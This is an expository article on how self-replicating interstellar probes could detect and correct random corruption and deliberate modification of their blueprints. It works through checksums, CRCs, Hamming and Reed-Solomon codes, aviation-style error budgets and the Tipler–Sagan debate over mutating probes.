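# Detecting Random Corruption and Deliberate Modification in Replicator Blueprints

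## What a replicator blueprint is and how it can change

A replicator is a machine that builds working copies of itself. The most debated kind is the self-replicating interstellar probe, a spacecraft that would fly to a nearby star, mine an asteroid there, build several more probes and send them on to further stars. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates that such probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

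Every probe carries a blueprint, which is the stored digital description and instructions from which it builds its offspring, and it must copy that blueprint into each of them. If a blueprint is 8×10⁹ bits, or one gigabyte, and a programme copies it 10¹¹ times, about once for each star in the galaxy, the total is 8×10²⁰ copied bits. Some bits may be copied wrongly by accident, and somebody may alter others on purpose. In both cases, the offspring builds from the changed blueprint it received.

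### The description tape

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. If a machine builds from a description, its offspring needs the description too, so the description would seem to need to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality* how von Neumann avoided this regress. His machine has a building unit, which reads an information tape and builds whatever the tape describes, and a copying unit, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit coordinates the two.

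Let M be the three units together and φ(M) the tape that describes them. When M receives φ(M), the building unit makes a second M, and the copying unit makes a second φ(M) for it. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the copying unit copies its symbols without interpreting them.

This double use of the tape also makes its errors hereditary. Suppose the copying unit gets one symbol wrong, so that the offspring receives φ(M′) instead of φ(M). The offspring's body is sound because the parent built it from its own correct tape. But when the offspring reproduces, it builds M′ and copies φ(M′) as accurately as it would have copied φ(M), so the fault first appears in the body of a grandchild. No mechanical test of the offspring's body would reveal the error; the parent would have to examine the offspring's tape. An error by the building unit usually does less lasting harm because it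 damages one body and leaves the tape intact.

Von Neumann wanted machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations", so that their descendants could grow more complex and take on harder tasks. Anyone launching probes is likely to want the opposite. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) advise against von Neumann's full architecture where safety matters. They argue that a simpler machine could still copy itself without being able to evolve. The format of the stored description also matters. Von Neumann preferred to store the consecutive steps of construction. A mutation in those steps can have an effect of almost any size, from a gross change of form to a fine adjustment, which gives evolution a wide range of variation to act on. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a plain description of the parts is safer to store.

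### Noticing a change and repairing it

A check value is a short number computed from the blueprint and recomputed later to see whether the blueprint has changed. For example, a toy blueprint might consist of the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 2, where 2 is the number of offspring each probe builds and 30 is filler that the machine never uses. The numbers add up to 51, which the designers record before launch. After copying the numbers, a probe adds up the copy and compares the total with 51. If a cosmic ray has flipped a single bit and turned the 2 into a 3, the total is 52 and the copy fails the check. A check value made by simple arithmetic like this is called a checksum.

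The sum of 51 has to come from the original blueprint. If a probe computed a new sum from its damaged copy, it would record 52, and every descendant with the same damage would pass the check.

The check can still miss changes. If a second accident lowers the 7 to a 6, the sum returns to 51 and the copy passes. Under random corruption, meaning changes that no agent chose, this requires a coincidence, and one can calculate how rare it is. Deliberate modification, meaning a change that an agent chooses, can pass at the first attempt. For example, someone who wants ten offspring per probe can write 10 in the last place and subtract eight from the filler, which keeps the sum at 51.

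For the design of a check, the only difference that matters between random corruption and deliberate modification is whether an agent chose the change. An agent can take the check into account when choosing a change, whereas where radiation strikes doesn't depend on how the check works. The agent might be an outsider, an insider in the launching civilization, or a probe redesigning itself. Neither motive nor harm affects the classification. A probe's change to its own offspring is a deliberate modification even if it is meant as an improvement, and a bit flip is random corruption even if it ruins a solar system.

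Detecting an error is also different from correcting it. A sum of 52 shows that a number changed but not which one, so the probe can discard the copy and make another but cannot repair it. Repair requires storing extra bits, as the blog post *Error correcting aliens* (2014) points out. The crudest method stores three copies, turning the gigabyte into three, and uses the majority value for each bit. One bad copy then does no harm, but if two copies are wrong in the same place, the machine restores the wrong value with no sign of an error.

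Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, call triple repetition highly inefficient and review more efficient codes. One of the simplest, the Hamming (7,4) code, adds three parity bits to every four bits of data. Each parity bit records whether a particular group of data bits holds an odd or an even number of ones. The three parity checks can pass or fail in eight combinations, one for no error and one for a single error in each of the seven positions, so the machine can locate a single flipped bit and flip it back. Two flipped bits also make at least one check fail, but the combination then points to a third bit that was correct. A machine that uses the code only to detect errors still catches the damage, but one that uses it for repair flips the correct bit and ends up with three wrong bits.

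If turning one valid message into another takes at least d flips, a code used only for detection catches any error of up to d − 1 flips. When used for repair, it can fix e flips only if 2e + 1 ≤ d. For the Hamming code, d is 3, so it can either detect two flips or repair one.

Repair requires only modest extra storage. Spacecraft already use a Reed-Solomon code that stores 255 eight-bit symbols for every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols in each block. This code would add about 14% to the size of the gigabyte blueprint. Detection requires far less, since a single 32-bit check value can cover the entire gigabyte.

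### The dispute over mutating probes

Discussion of checks in the literature on probes began with an argument about extraterrestrials. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any species engaged in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor", as quoted in Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments*. Its probes should have reached the solar system long ago, he reasoned, and because nobody has found any, he concluded that no such species exists.

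Before Tipler made his argument, Michael Arbib, a computer scientist who proposed self-replicating probes in 1974, had already asked "What if they start to mutate?", as Freitas and Merkle record. In reply to Tipler, Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in *Physics Today* (March 1982), that the machines would mutate as life does, "because no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction", and that cosmic rays would keep altering them in flight. He thought they might compete with their makers for raw materials or come home deranged. In the same issue, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that any encoded rule against probes cannibalizing one another would eventually fail, since infallible self-repair would take infinite energy.

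Even if the Nadjs are right about infallibility, a designer needs only a failure rate low enough for 10¹¹ copies, which is a finite requirement. According to Ellery and Eiben, the resources used for error correction rise only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

Carl Sagan and William Newman generalized the worry in their 1983 paper, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They held that no prudent civilization would build such probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their home world, or to break through any limit on their reproduction and convert the matter of the galaxy into more probes. The absence of probes would then be a sign of other civilizations' prudence. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much faster rate of replication than Tipler had.

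Sagan and Newman's fear would come true only if a harmful mutation occurred and the mutant could then reproduce. Tipler had already addressed the second condition in the paper they were attacking. He conceded that mutation was dangerous but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley revived the argument almost three decades later, suggesting that such restrictions could leave any mutant stillborn and that "a simple checksum might suffice".

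Wiley supports this with two comparisons. The first is with computer memory, where each bit leaks charge and the computer has to keep refreshing it. Wiley nevertheless judges, without giving a figure, that the worldwide rate of errors that escape both detection and correction is negligible. The second is with the human body, which goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the galaxy, yet many people never develop cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a cancerous line of probes across the whole galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before any engineering reduces it further.

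The arithmetic is fine, but the comparison is loose. It assumes that one probe replication is as safe as one cell division, and nobody has evidence for that. The outcomes also differ, because a tumour ordinarily dies with its host and a runaway line of probes has no host. The comparison supports only the more modest claim that 10¹¹ is a plausible number of copyings for a copying system to get through.

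All of this concerns only accidents. Wiley sets aside the case of a civilization that releases harmful probes on purpose because neither side had it in mind, so the remark about a simple checksum was not meant to address deliberate modification. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, reviews the exchange between Sagan and Tipler and finds no clear winner, but sympathizes with Tipler's conclusion.

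### Two engineering proposals

Seven years before Wiley's aside, Freitas and Merkle described a mechanism that puts a checksum function inside the replication program, where it serves as an activation key. If the computed value is wrong, construction halts, or the machine tags itself for disposal or destroys itself. A machine whose checksum catches an error therefore leaves no descendants, as Tipler's answer requires.

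The checking routine is part of the program it protects, so a change that disables the comparison also disables the key. Radiation is unlikely to cause such a change. If the routine occupies one kilobyte of the gigabyte, only about one random flip in a million lands in it. But an agent who wanted to alter the blueprint would target the routine first.

Ellery and Eiben, who are designing a replicator for the Moon, rely on correction instead of the refusal used by Freitas and Merkle. To make the replicator unable to evolve, they want to repair errors before its offspring can inherit them. They suggest storing perhaps five copies of the instructions, following the Space Shuttle's five redundant computers, with several nested layers of error-correcting code. They call a bit error rate (the chance that a given bit is wrong) of 10⁻¹⁵ desirable. An earlier probe design by Freitas, from 1980, relied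 on plain redundancy and kept the machine's description of itself in six data caches.

Coding is only one of Ellery and Eiben's safeguards. They would also fix the weights of the machines' neural networks so that the machines cannot learn, and give them radios that only receive. Two kill switches would make the machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals available only from a central supply at the lunar south pole. These switches would not work for an interstellar probe, which is meant to live off whatever it finds, and Ellery and Eiben note that the sodium and chlorine switch would fail even on Mars. A probe must therefore rely much more on its coding than the lunar machines do, and over far more copies, since the lunar plan stops at about two million machines. Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge that coding may only slow evolution, because in a population that keeps growing,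 some copying error eventually gets through.

Neither scheme covers faults outside the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly made robot arm might pass its defect on to the arms it builds, "even with an unchanged blueprint". *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) extends the point to whole probes, whose machinery can degrade over the generations until replication collapses, even though every bit of the blueprint stays correct.

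Which check to use for the blueprint depends on how many of the 10¹¹ copies will arrive corrupted and how many of those each kind of check would miss. It also depends on whether the changes come from radiation and worn machinery or from someone who knows how the check works.

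## How many corrupted blueprints will reach the check

Choosing a check starts with estimating how many corrupted blueprints it will receive and deciding how many may get through. A check that misses one corrupted blueprint in a million would be ample for a programme that produces ten of them, but far too weak for one that produces a trillion, because about a million would get through.

### The aviation procedure

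Aircraft designers face the same problem with the data that passes between flight computers. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, by Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a procedure that starts from the harm an error could cause. The designers list the functions that depend on the data. For each function, they determine the worst result an undetected error could have and set the highest probability of that result they will accept. They then measure how often errors occur and work out how many of those would be dangerous. If dangerous errors are more frequent than the accepted limit, the check has to catch enough of them to bring the undetected ones within it.

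Their worked example is an imaginary autopilot. Its control panel sends each change of altitude as an increase or decrease, so a single wrong message can leave the aircraft holding the wrong altitude and lead to a midair collision. The limit for such a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The panel sends 72,000 messages an hour, each 512 bits long, over a link that gets one bit in 10⁸ wrong, so an average of 0.37 damaged messages arrive every hour. To stay within the limit, the check may miss at most about three in every billion damaged messages.

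Only four of the 512 bits hold the change of altitude. If errors in the other 508 were harmless, a check that missed three in ten million would be enough. Koopman and colleagues still advise designers to treat the whole message as critical if any bit is critical, because the check normally covers the whole message and its performance on a few chosen bits is hard to work out.

They also require engineers to test the equipment in the worst conditions it will meet, and again as it ages, because the bit error rate in a published standard is a requirement and not a guarantee. The checking hardware can fail too. The example uses an assumed failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is acceptable only if somebody tests the hardware before every three-hour flight. A probe might fly for 500 years between neighbouring stars (Kowald's figure). At the same failure rate, checking hardware that was not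 tested or repaired on the way would have about a 35% chance of being broken on arrival.

### A budget for probes

A limit per hour is of little use to a probe programme, because one runaway line of probes could do the damage whichever century it started in. The limit has to cover the whole programme, from the first launch to the last copy. The aviation steps then reduce to one formula:

expected harmful escapes = copies × probability that a copy is corrupted × undetected fraction × share of escapes that still work and do harm

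An escape is a corrupted blueprint that passes the check, and the undetected fraction is the share of corrupted blueprints that escape. When the expected number of harmful escapes is small, it roughly equals the probability of at least one, so an expected number of 0.001 means about one chance in a thousand.

Most damaged blueprints would presumably build a machine that doesn't work, or one that works as before, so the share that do harm is probably far below 1. But nobody has a replicator on which to measure that share. Setting it to 1, its highest possible value, treats every escape as harmful, much as Koopman and colleagues treat every bit of a message as critical. This can overstate the danger from escapes but cannot understate it. It also simplifies the budget, because the largest undetected fraction the programme can allow is then the accepted limit divided by the number of corrupted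 copies.

### How many copies

The figure of 10¹¹ copies, one for each star, is Wiley's estimate, meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars at 2.5×10¹¹. Wiley also allows that one society might run up to ten such missions, which would take the total above 10¹².

The number grows much faster if the probes leave the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization able to cross its own galaxy could also send replicating probes to others, since the main difference is a longer flight. According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), something leaving today at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. With 10¹¹ stars in each, settling every star would take 2×10²¹ copies. *A Map of the Universe* gives the same number for the stars our radio signals can reach. Real probes would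 be slower. At a steady half of light speed, they could go half as far and reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies.

Going from one galaxy to 20 billion multiplies every count below by 20 billion. Adding 35 bits to a good check value would compensate for this, because each added bit roughly halves the fraction of corrupted blueprints that go undetected.

### Two bit error rates

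Ellery and Eiben want a bit error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for replicators, and say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. They also give a formula, from work on biological mutation, for the chance that a copy is perfect: F = e^(−RL), where R is the error rate per symbol and L is the number of symbols.

For a blueprint of 8×10⁹ bits and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, RL is 8, so the average copy has eight wrong bits and the chance of a perfect one is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. Of 10¹¹ copies made directly from a sound blueprint, about 34 million would be perfect and the rest corrupted. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, RL is 0.000008, so about eight copies in a million would be corrupted, or about 800,000 in the whole programme.

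If the launching civilization borrows the aviation figure and accepts 10⁻⁹ expected escapes over the whole programme, the check can miss at most a 10⁻²⁰ fraction of corrupted copies at the worse error rate and about 10⁻¹⁵ at the better one. Reducing the error rate a millionfold loosens this limit by a factor of only about 125,000, because at the worse rate most corrupted copies contain several errors and the check has to reject each copy only once.

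Ellery and Eiben justify an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit by multiplying it by a population of a million machines, which gives 10⁻⁹, the rate they call routine. But that product is the chance that one particular bit is wrong somewhere in the population. A one-gigabyte blueprint has eight billion bits, so a million copies would still include about eight corrupted ones. Their claim would hold for a blueprint of a million bits, where the expected number is 0.001. They mention that the acceptable rate depends on the size of the machine's genome, but they leave the size out of the calculation. For 10¹¹ copies of a one-gigabyte blueprint, the error rate would have to fall to about 10⁻²¹ to bring the expected number of corrupted copies down to one.

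### Correcting errors before the check

The budget counts only the probability of corruption that remains after error correction. Correction can lower that probability greatly, so no copying circuit has to reach 10⁻²¹ on its own.

Without error correction, a probe that discarded bad copies and tried again would need about 3,000 attempts to get one perfect gigabyte at an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Each failed attempt would be another chance for the check to accept a corrupted copy.

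Even majority voting, the crudest method, makes errors very rare. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that two of three copies are wrong is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. A vote among five goes wrong when three are wrong, with probability about 10p³. For p = 10⁻⁹, the results are:

| Stored copies of each bit | Chance that the restored bit is wrong | Corrupted blueprints among 10¹¹ |
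|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | nearly all |
| 3 | 3×10⁻¹⁸ | about 2,400 |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | about 0.000008 |

Five copies of the gigabyte would weigh less than a billionth of a gram if stored at the density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at about 9×10²⁰ bits per gram.

Blueprints also decay in storage, and a probe spends most of its time in flight. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that digital information could last for millions or even billions of years, because the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. They cite Finnveden's calculation, made in reply to a comment, of how much storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years.

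Finnveden takes a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5×10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumes that the computer resets each bit once a day to the value most of its copies hold. A bit with no spare copies has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte will probably have about a million errors. With five, it has about a 99.99% chance of having none. Finnveden then stores all five petabytes at each of five sites to protect against earthquakes and accidental deletion, for a total of 25 petabytes.

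A galaxy-wide programme is less demanding than this. If 10¹¹ probes each carry a gigabyte for 500 years, the total exposure is 5×10¹³ gigabyte-years, a twentieth of that in Finnveden's case of storing a petabyte for a billion years. Under the same assumptions, with five copies and a daily vote, the expected number of corrupted blueprints across all flights would be 0.000005.

The daily vote is essential. If a probe with three copies votes only once, on arrival, damage builds up for 500 years and about one probe in six restores at least one bit wrongly. Voting daily reduces this to about one in a million. Koopman and colleagues recommend similar periodic checks, known as scrubbing, for data stored in aircraft.

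Finnveden's failure rate is for memory on Earth, and interstellar radiation could raise it. If the rate were a hundred times higher, the expected number of corrupted blueprints with five copies would rise a millionfold, to about five. Using seven copies would reduce it to less than one in ten million.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that errors occur independently. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once, and proposes keeping copies in distant places. A lone probe can't do that, but a probe destroyed by a meteor has no offspring to inherit the errors. A defective circuit that writes the same wrong bit into all five copies would matter more, because voting can't correct an error that all the copies share. If this happened once in 10¹² copyings, it would produce an expected 0.1 corrupted blueprints over the programme, more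 than ten thousand times as many as the table gives for five copies. Nobody could rule out that rate in advance, since Koopman and colleagues warn that engineers cannot determine the error probabilities of complex electronics. The probe can detect such an error only by comparing the restored blueprint with a check value from elsewhere, so even very strong correction needs a check after it.

### Errors along a chain of copies

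The counts so far cover only new damage. A probe copies its blueprint from its parent, so it also inherits any damage that earlier checks missed. If each generation adds new damage with probability P, a probe g generations from the launch has a damaged blueprint with probability about gP, as long as gP is small.

The number of generations depends on how the probes spread. If they hop between neighbouring stars, which Kowald assumes are five light years apart, a line of probes that travels 50,000 light years goes through 10,000 generations. At a bit error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and with no check, about 8% of the blueprints at the far end would be damaged, compared with 0.0008% of copies made directly from the original. Launching many probes straight to distant targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose for other galaxies, would involve far fewer generations and so less inherited damage.

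A check prevents this build-up only if its reference value comes from the original blueprint, as the sum of 51 did in the toy example. If each probe computes a new value after landing, damage from the flight passes every later check and the 8% remains. If the probe instead carries a value that the designers set before launch, a damaged blueprint fails on arrival unless the check misses it. A check that misses one corrupted blueprint in a million reduces the 8% to about eight in a hundred million.

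A damaged blueprint that happens to share the original's check value will pass the check, and so will all its exact copies. Any further damage, however, will be tested against the same fixed value. That value is easy to protect because it is short enough to store hundreds of times over. Random damage to it would almost always make sound blueprints fail, so the programme would lose probes but would not accept a mutant.

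Kowald's argument about worn machinery shows how a chain of copies degrades without a fixed reference. In a toy model, each probe works 5% less well than its parent, so after n generations its performance is 0.95ⁿ of the original. Replication stops after 45 generations, when performance has fallen to 10%, and the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. Kowald thinks designers would accept this, because greater precision would slow replication and nobody would live long enough to hear from the distant stars. That reasoning is much weaker for the blueprint, where extra accuracy takes a little storage and some computing.

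Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that several layers of error detection and correction, together with a limit on the number of generations, would eliminate any such catastrophe. Error detection and correction doesn't address Kowald's problem, because the probes Kowald describes fail "without a single bit being changed". Ellery also suggests precise measurement and calibration of the machinery, which addresses the problem provided the probes calibrate against a standard that doesn't drift from parent to child.

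The generation limit would cap inherited damage in the blueprint too, but it would also restrict how far the probes could travel. With hops of five light years, a limit of 100 generations would stop them 500 light years from home. A limit of 10,000 would let them travel 50,000 light years, about half the width of the galaxy, but it would let the 8% through unless the blueprints were also checked against a fixed value.

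## Checksums and cyclic redundancy checks against random errors

The undetected fraction in the budget depends on how the check computes its value and on how many bits are wrong. At a low error rate, most corrupted copies have only one or two wrong bits, and the common checks differ most in how well they detect errors this small.

### Adding up the blocks

The simplest checks divide the blueprint into blocks, here of 32 bits, and combine them into a single block, the check value. In an exclusive-or checksum, each bit of the check value is the parity of the bits at that position in all the blocks. The checksum detects any single flipped bit, but two flips at the same position cancel. The second flip has about a 1 in 32 chance of landing at the same position as the first, so the checksum misses about 3% of two-bit errors.

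Ordinary addition misses about half as many, because it carries. If two bits in one column both change from 0 to 1, the total rises by twice that column's value, which changes the next column. The total stays the same only if one bit rises and the other falls, which happens half the time when the data holds as many ones as zeros. The leftmost column is weaker because the computer discards its carry. For a check value of k bits, the share missed is (k + 1)/2k², or 1.61% for 32 bits. Koopman and colleagues measured 1.57% in simulations with 1,024 bits of data. If the computer adds the lost carry back in at the right-hand end, the share falls slightly, to 1.52%.

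These figures are for data with an even mix of ones and zeros, which is roughly the worst case for a checksum. A compressed blueprint would have a similar mix.

At a bit error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, about three of the 10¹¹ copies would have exactly two wrong bits. An exclusive-or checksum would miss an expected 0.1 of these copies and an addition checksum 0.05, which is still 50 million times the limit of 10⁻⁹ taken from aviation. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, about a billion copies would have exactly two wrong bits, and the addition checksum would miss about 17 million of them.

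Addition also ignores the order of the blocks. The toy blueprint 12, 7, 30, 2 adds up to 51, and so does 2, 7, 30, 12, under which each probe would build twelve offspring instead of two. A copying fault that only reorders blocks will always pass the check.

### Making the position of a block count

The Fletcher checksum catches most changes of order by keeping a second total. After adding each block to the first total, it adds the first total to the second. For the toy blueprint, the first total runs through 12, 19, 49 and 51, and the second ends at 12 + 19 + 49 + 51 = 131. The reordered blueprint has the same first total, 51, but its second total is 101.

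A change can still leave both totals the same. *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations* (Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of three neighbouring values that change by x, −2x and x. The blueprint 12, 8, 28, 3 has the same totals as the original, 51 and 131, but its probes build three offspring each.

The Fletcher checksum also has a length limit. The 32-bit version consists of two 16-bit totals that wrap round at 65,535. The second total weights each block by its position, so two blocks 65,535 places apart count equally, and opposite flips of the same bit in them cancel. Maxino's *Revisiting Fletcher and Adler Checksums* reports that the check catches every two-bit error only in data shorter than 65,535 blocks of 16 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. The gigabyte blueprint is more than 7,000 times as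 long. At any length, the check also misses a block of 16 zeros that turns into 16 ones, because both count as zero in this arithmetic.

The Adler checksum is a variant of the Fletcher checksum that computes its sums modulo the prime 65,521 to mix the bits better. Although many programmers believed this was an improvement, Maxino found the Adler checksum about 25% slower and, in most cases, worse at detecting errors, because it has fewer possible check values.

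*An Improved Modular Addition Checksum Algorithm* (Koopman, 2023) describes a method that keeps a single total but can detect errors that Fletcher's two totals miss. It treats the whole blueprint as one large number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. With two decimal digits for each block, the toy blueprint becomes 12,073,002, and dividing by 97 leaves 91. The reordered version leaves 25, and the version with three offspring, which passed both of Fletcher's totals, leaves 95, so the method detects both changes.

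A machine can compute the remainder one block at a time, without holding the enormous number. It shifts the running remainder one block to the left, adds the next block, takes the remainder again and repeats. The actual algorithm finishes with a block of zeros. Without those zeros, a flipped bit in the last block could change just one bit of the check value, and flipping the same bit of the stored value would then hide the error.

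The 32-bit version divides by 4,294,967,291 and catches every two-bit error in up to 134,217,720 bytes, about a thousand times Fletcher's limit. A variant replaces one bit of the remainder with a parity bit, which detects any odd number of flipped bits, so it also catches every three-bit error. Koopman lists the same length limit for this variant. Eight such check values would cover the gigabyte. The evidence for the 32-bit version is partly experimental, with no two-bit errors missed in 50 million trials on a megabyte of data and a million at the length limit. Koopman still recommends a cyclic redundancy check when lives depend on the result.

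### A cyclic redundancy check by hand

A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, also keeps a remainder, but it divides polynomials instead of ordinary numbers. The bits are the coefficients, so 1101 stands for x³ + x² + 1. The arithmetic has no carries, so 1 + 1 equals 0, and addition and subtraction are both exclusive-or. The fixed polynomial that divides the data is called the generator.

Take the data 1101 and the generator 1011, which stands for x³ + x + 1. The generator has degree 3, so the check value will have three bits, and the calculation starts by adding three zeros to the data. Each step then places the generator under the leftmost remaining 1 and takes the exclusive-or:

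```
1101000
1011       leaves 0110000
 1011      leaves 0011100
  1011     leaves 0001010
   1011    leaves 0000001
```

The remainder is 001. Replacing the three zeros with it gives the codeword 1101001, which is exactly divisible by the generator, 1011. To check a copy, a machine divides it by the generator and tests whether the remainder is zero.

An error can be written in the same way, with a 1 wherever a bit flips. The damaged word is the exclusive-or of the codeword and the error. Since the codeword leaves no remainder, any remainder comes from the error alone. An error therefore passes the check if and only if it leaves no remainder itself, as *Fast CRCs (Extended Version)* (2010) states. The errors that pass are exactly the multiples of the generator.

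The smallest error pattern that a CRC misses is 0001011, the generator itself. It turns 1101001 into 1100010, which reads as the data 1100 with the correct check value 010. The CRC would miss the same three flips in any data, so its performance, unlike that of a checksum, doesn't depend on the contents of the blueprint. Anyone altering a blueprint on purpose can avoid detection by choosing changes that form a multiple of the generator.

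This rule also shows which errors a CRC is certain to catch. A single flipped bit gives a polynomial with one term, which no generator with two or more terms divides. Two flips j places apart give xʲ + 1, multiplied by a power of x if the pair is shifted. The generator 1011 doesn't divide any polynomial of this form until j reaches 7, and two bits in a seven-bit codeword are at most six places apart. This CRC therefore catches every one-bit and two-bit error but can miss three flips, so its Hamming distance is 3. Its 16 codewords form a version of the Hamming (7,4) code. If the codeword were one bit longer, the error 10000001 would fit and go undetected, and the Hamming distance would drop to 2.

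Bursts, meaning errors that all lie within a short span, are easier to catch. A multiple of a generator of degree k spans at least k + 1 bits, so the check detects every burst of k bits or fewer. Among bursts of exactly k + 1 bits, it misses only the one that matches the generator. For 1011 that is one of four possible bursts (1001, 1011, 1101 and 1111), and in general it is one in 2ᵏ⁻¹. For longer bursts with random contents, Sheinwald and colleagues put the chance of a miss at one in 2ᵏ. A 32-bit CRC thus catches every burst of up to 32 bits and misses about one in four billion of the longer ones.

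The same fraction applies when damage replaces the data with random bits. Of the 128 possible seven-bit words, 16 are codewords, and 15 of these are wrong. The chance that a random word passes without being the original is therefore 15/128, slightly less than 1/8, or 2⁻³. For a k-bit check, the chance is slightly less than 2⁻ᵏ. Koopman and colleagues point out that the choice of k-bit check hardly matters against completely random data. A CRC is worth the extra work because it is better than simpler checks at detecting errors that flip only a few bits.

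### How the guarantee shrinks with length

A short CRC is enough for the autopilot in the aviation report because it always catches errors of one or two bits. Koopman and colleagues propose a CRC of only ten bits for the autopilot's 512-bit messages. Against random data it would miss about one message in a thousand, far more than the three in a billion allowed. But at the link's error rate of 10⁻⁸, messages with three wrong bits occur only about 1.7×10⁻¹² times an hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹ even if the CRC misses all of them.

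For data with n bits, counting the check value, the chance of an escape is roughly

C(n, d) × u × pᵈ

where d is the Hamming distance, p is the bit error rate and u is the undetected share of d-bit errors. C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d bits out of n. Raising d by one multiplies the result by another factor of p, which is tiny, and only partly offsets this by increasing the number of combinations. The Hamming distance therefore usually matters more than u.

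The generator determines how long the data can be before d drops. The standard CRC-32 generator, which Ethernet uses, catches every three-bit error in up to 91,607 bits of data, every four-bit error in up to 2,974 bits, and every five-bit error in up to 268 bits. Another 32-bit generator, x³² + x²⁹ + x¹⁸ + x¹⁴ + x³ + 1 (0x90022004 in the notation of Koopman and colleagues), catches every five-bit error in up to 32,738 bits. An error that flips six bits in the pattern of this generator's six terms goes undetected, so its Hamming distance cannot be higher than 6.

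A poorly chosen generator polynomial makes a CRC detect fewer errors than its size allows. *Fast CRCs (Extended Version)* mentions x³² + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1, which can miss a four-bit error once the total length exceeds 33 bits. A CRC misses any error pattern that is a multiple of its generator. When this generator is multiplied by x + 1, most terms cancel, leaving x³³ + x³² + x⁵ + 1, a pattern of four flipped bits within 34 bits.

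A good CRC misses far fewer errors than the older checksums. Sheinwald and colleagues estimate that, for independent errors in eight-kilobyte blocks, Fletcher's checksum misses about 12,000 times as many errors as a 32-bit CRC, and Adler's about 22,000 times as many.

### Checking a gigabyte in blocks

CRC-32 catches every two-bit error only up to a total length of 2³² − 1 bits, or about 4.3 billion. A blueprint of 8×10⁹ bits is nearly twice as long. If one CRC-32 covers all of it, it will miss two flipped bits that are exactly 4,294,967,295 places apart, and about 3.7 billion pairs of bits in the blueprint are that far apart.

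How much this matters depends on the error rate. A rate of 10⁻¹² is at the low end of the range that Sheinwald and colleagues quote for wired links. At that rate, both bits of a given pair flip with probability 10⁻²⁴, so the expected number of escapes over 10¹¹ copies is about 0.0004, far above the limit of 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number is 4×10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit only because double flips are so rare at that rate.

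Dividing the blueprint into blocks, each with its own check value, restores the guarantee. With 0x90022004 and blocks of 32,738 bits, the gigabyte needs 244,365 blocks. No error of five flips or fewer can escape within a block. At an error rate of 10⁻¹², the chance that a given block has six wrong bits is

C(32,770, 6) × (10⁻¹²)⁶ ≈ 1.7×10⁻⁴⁸

where 32,770 is the length of the block with its check value. The whole programme copies about 2.4×10¹⁶ blocks, so the expected number with six wrong bits is 4×10⁻³², and the CRC would catch nearly all of those too.

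Intermediate choices include the 32-bit generators that Koopman and colleagues list, which catch every three-bit error in blocks of up to 2,147,483,646 bits. Four check values, 16 bytes in all, would cover the gigabyte. For each option, the table gives the expected number of blocks, over 10¹¹ copies, with enough wrong bits that the check could miss the error. The check would still detect the errors in most of these blocks.

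| Check | Flips needed to escape | Blocks with that many flips at 10⁻¹² | Blocks with that many flips at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CRC-32 over the gigabyte | 2 | 3.2 million | nearly 10¹¹ |
| Long-range CRC over each quarter | 4 | 0.3 | 57 billion |
| CRC-32 over blocks of 91,607 bits | 4 | 3×10⁻¹⁴ | 0.03 |
| 0x90022004 over blocks of 32,738 bits | 6 | 4×10⁻³² | 4×10⁻¹⁴ |

An error rate of 10⁻⁹ damages nearly every copy, but with the smallest blocks even this rate stays within the limit. Small blocks also reduce recopying, because a probe can replace only the bad ones. At this rate, it would find about eight in each copy and replace some 33 kilobytes, instead of recopying the whole gigabyte thousands of times.

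In return, the check values take up about one megabyte instead of four bytes. That is only 0.1% of the blueprint, but the designers have to fix the whole list before launch and protect it as carefully as they would a single value.

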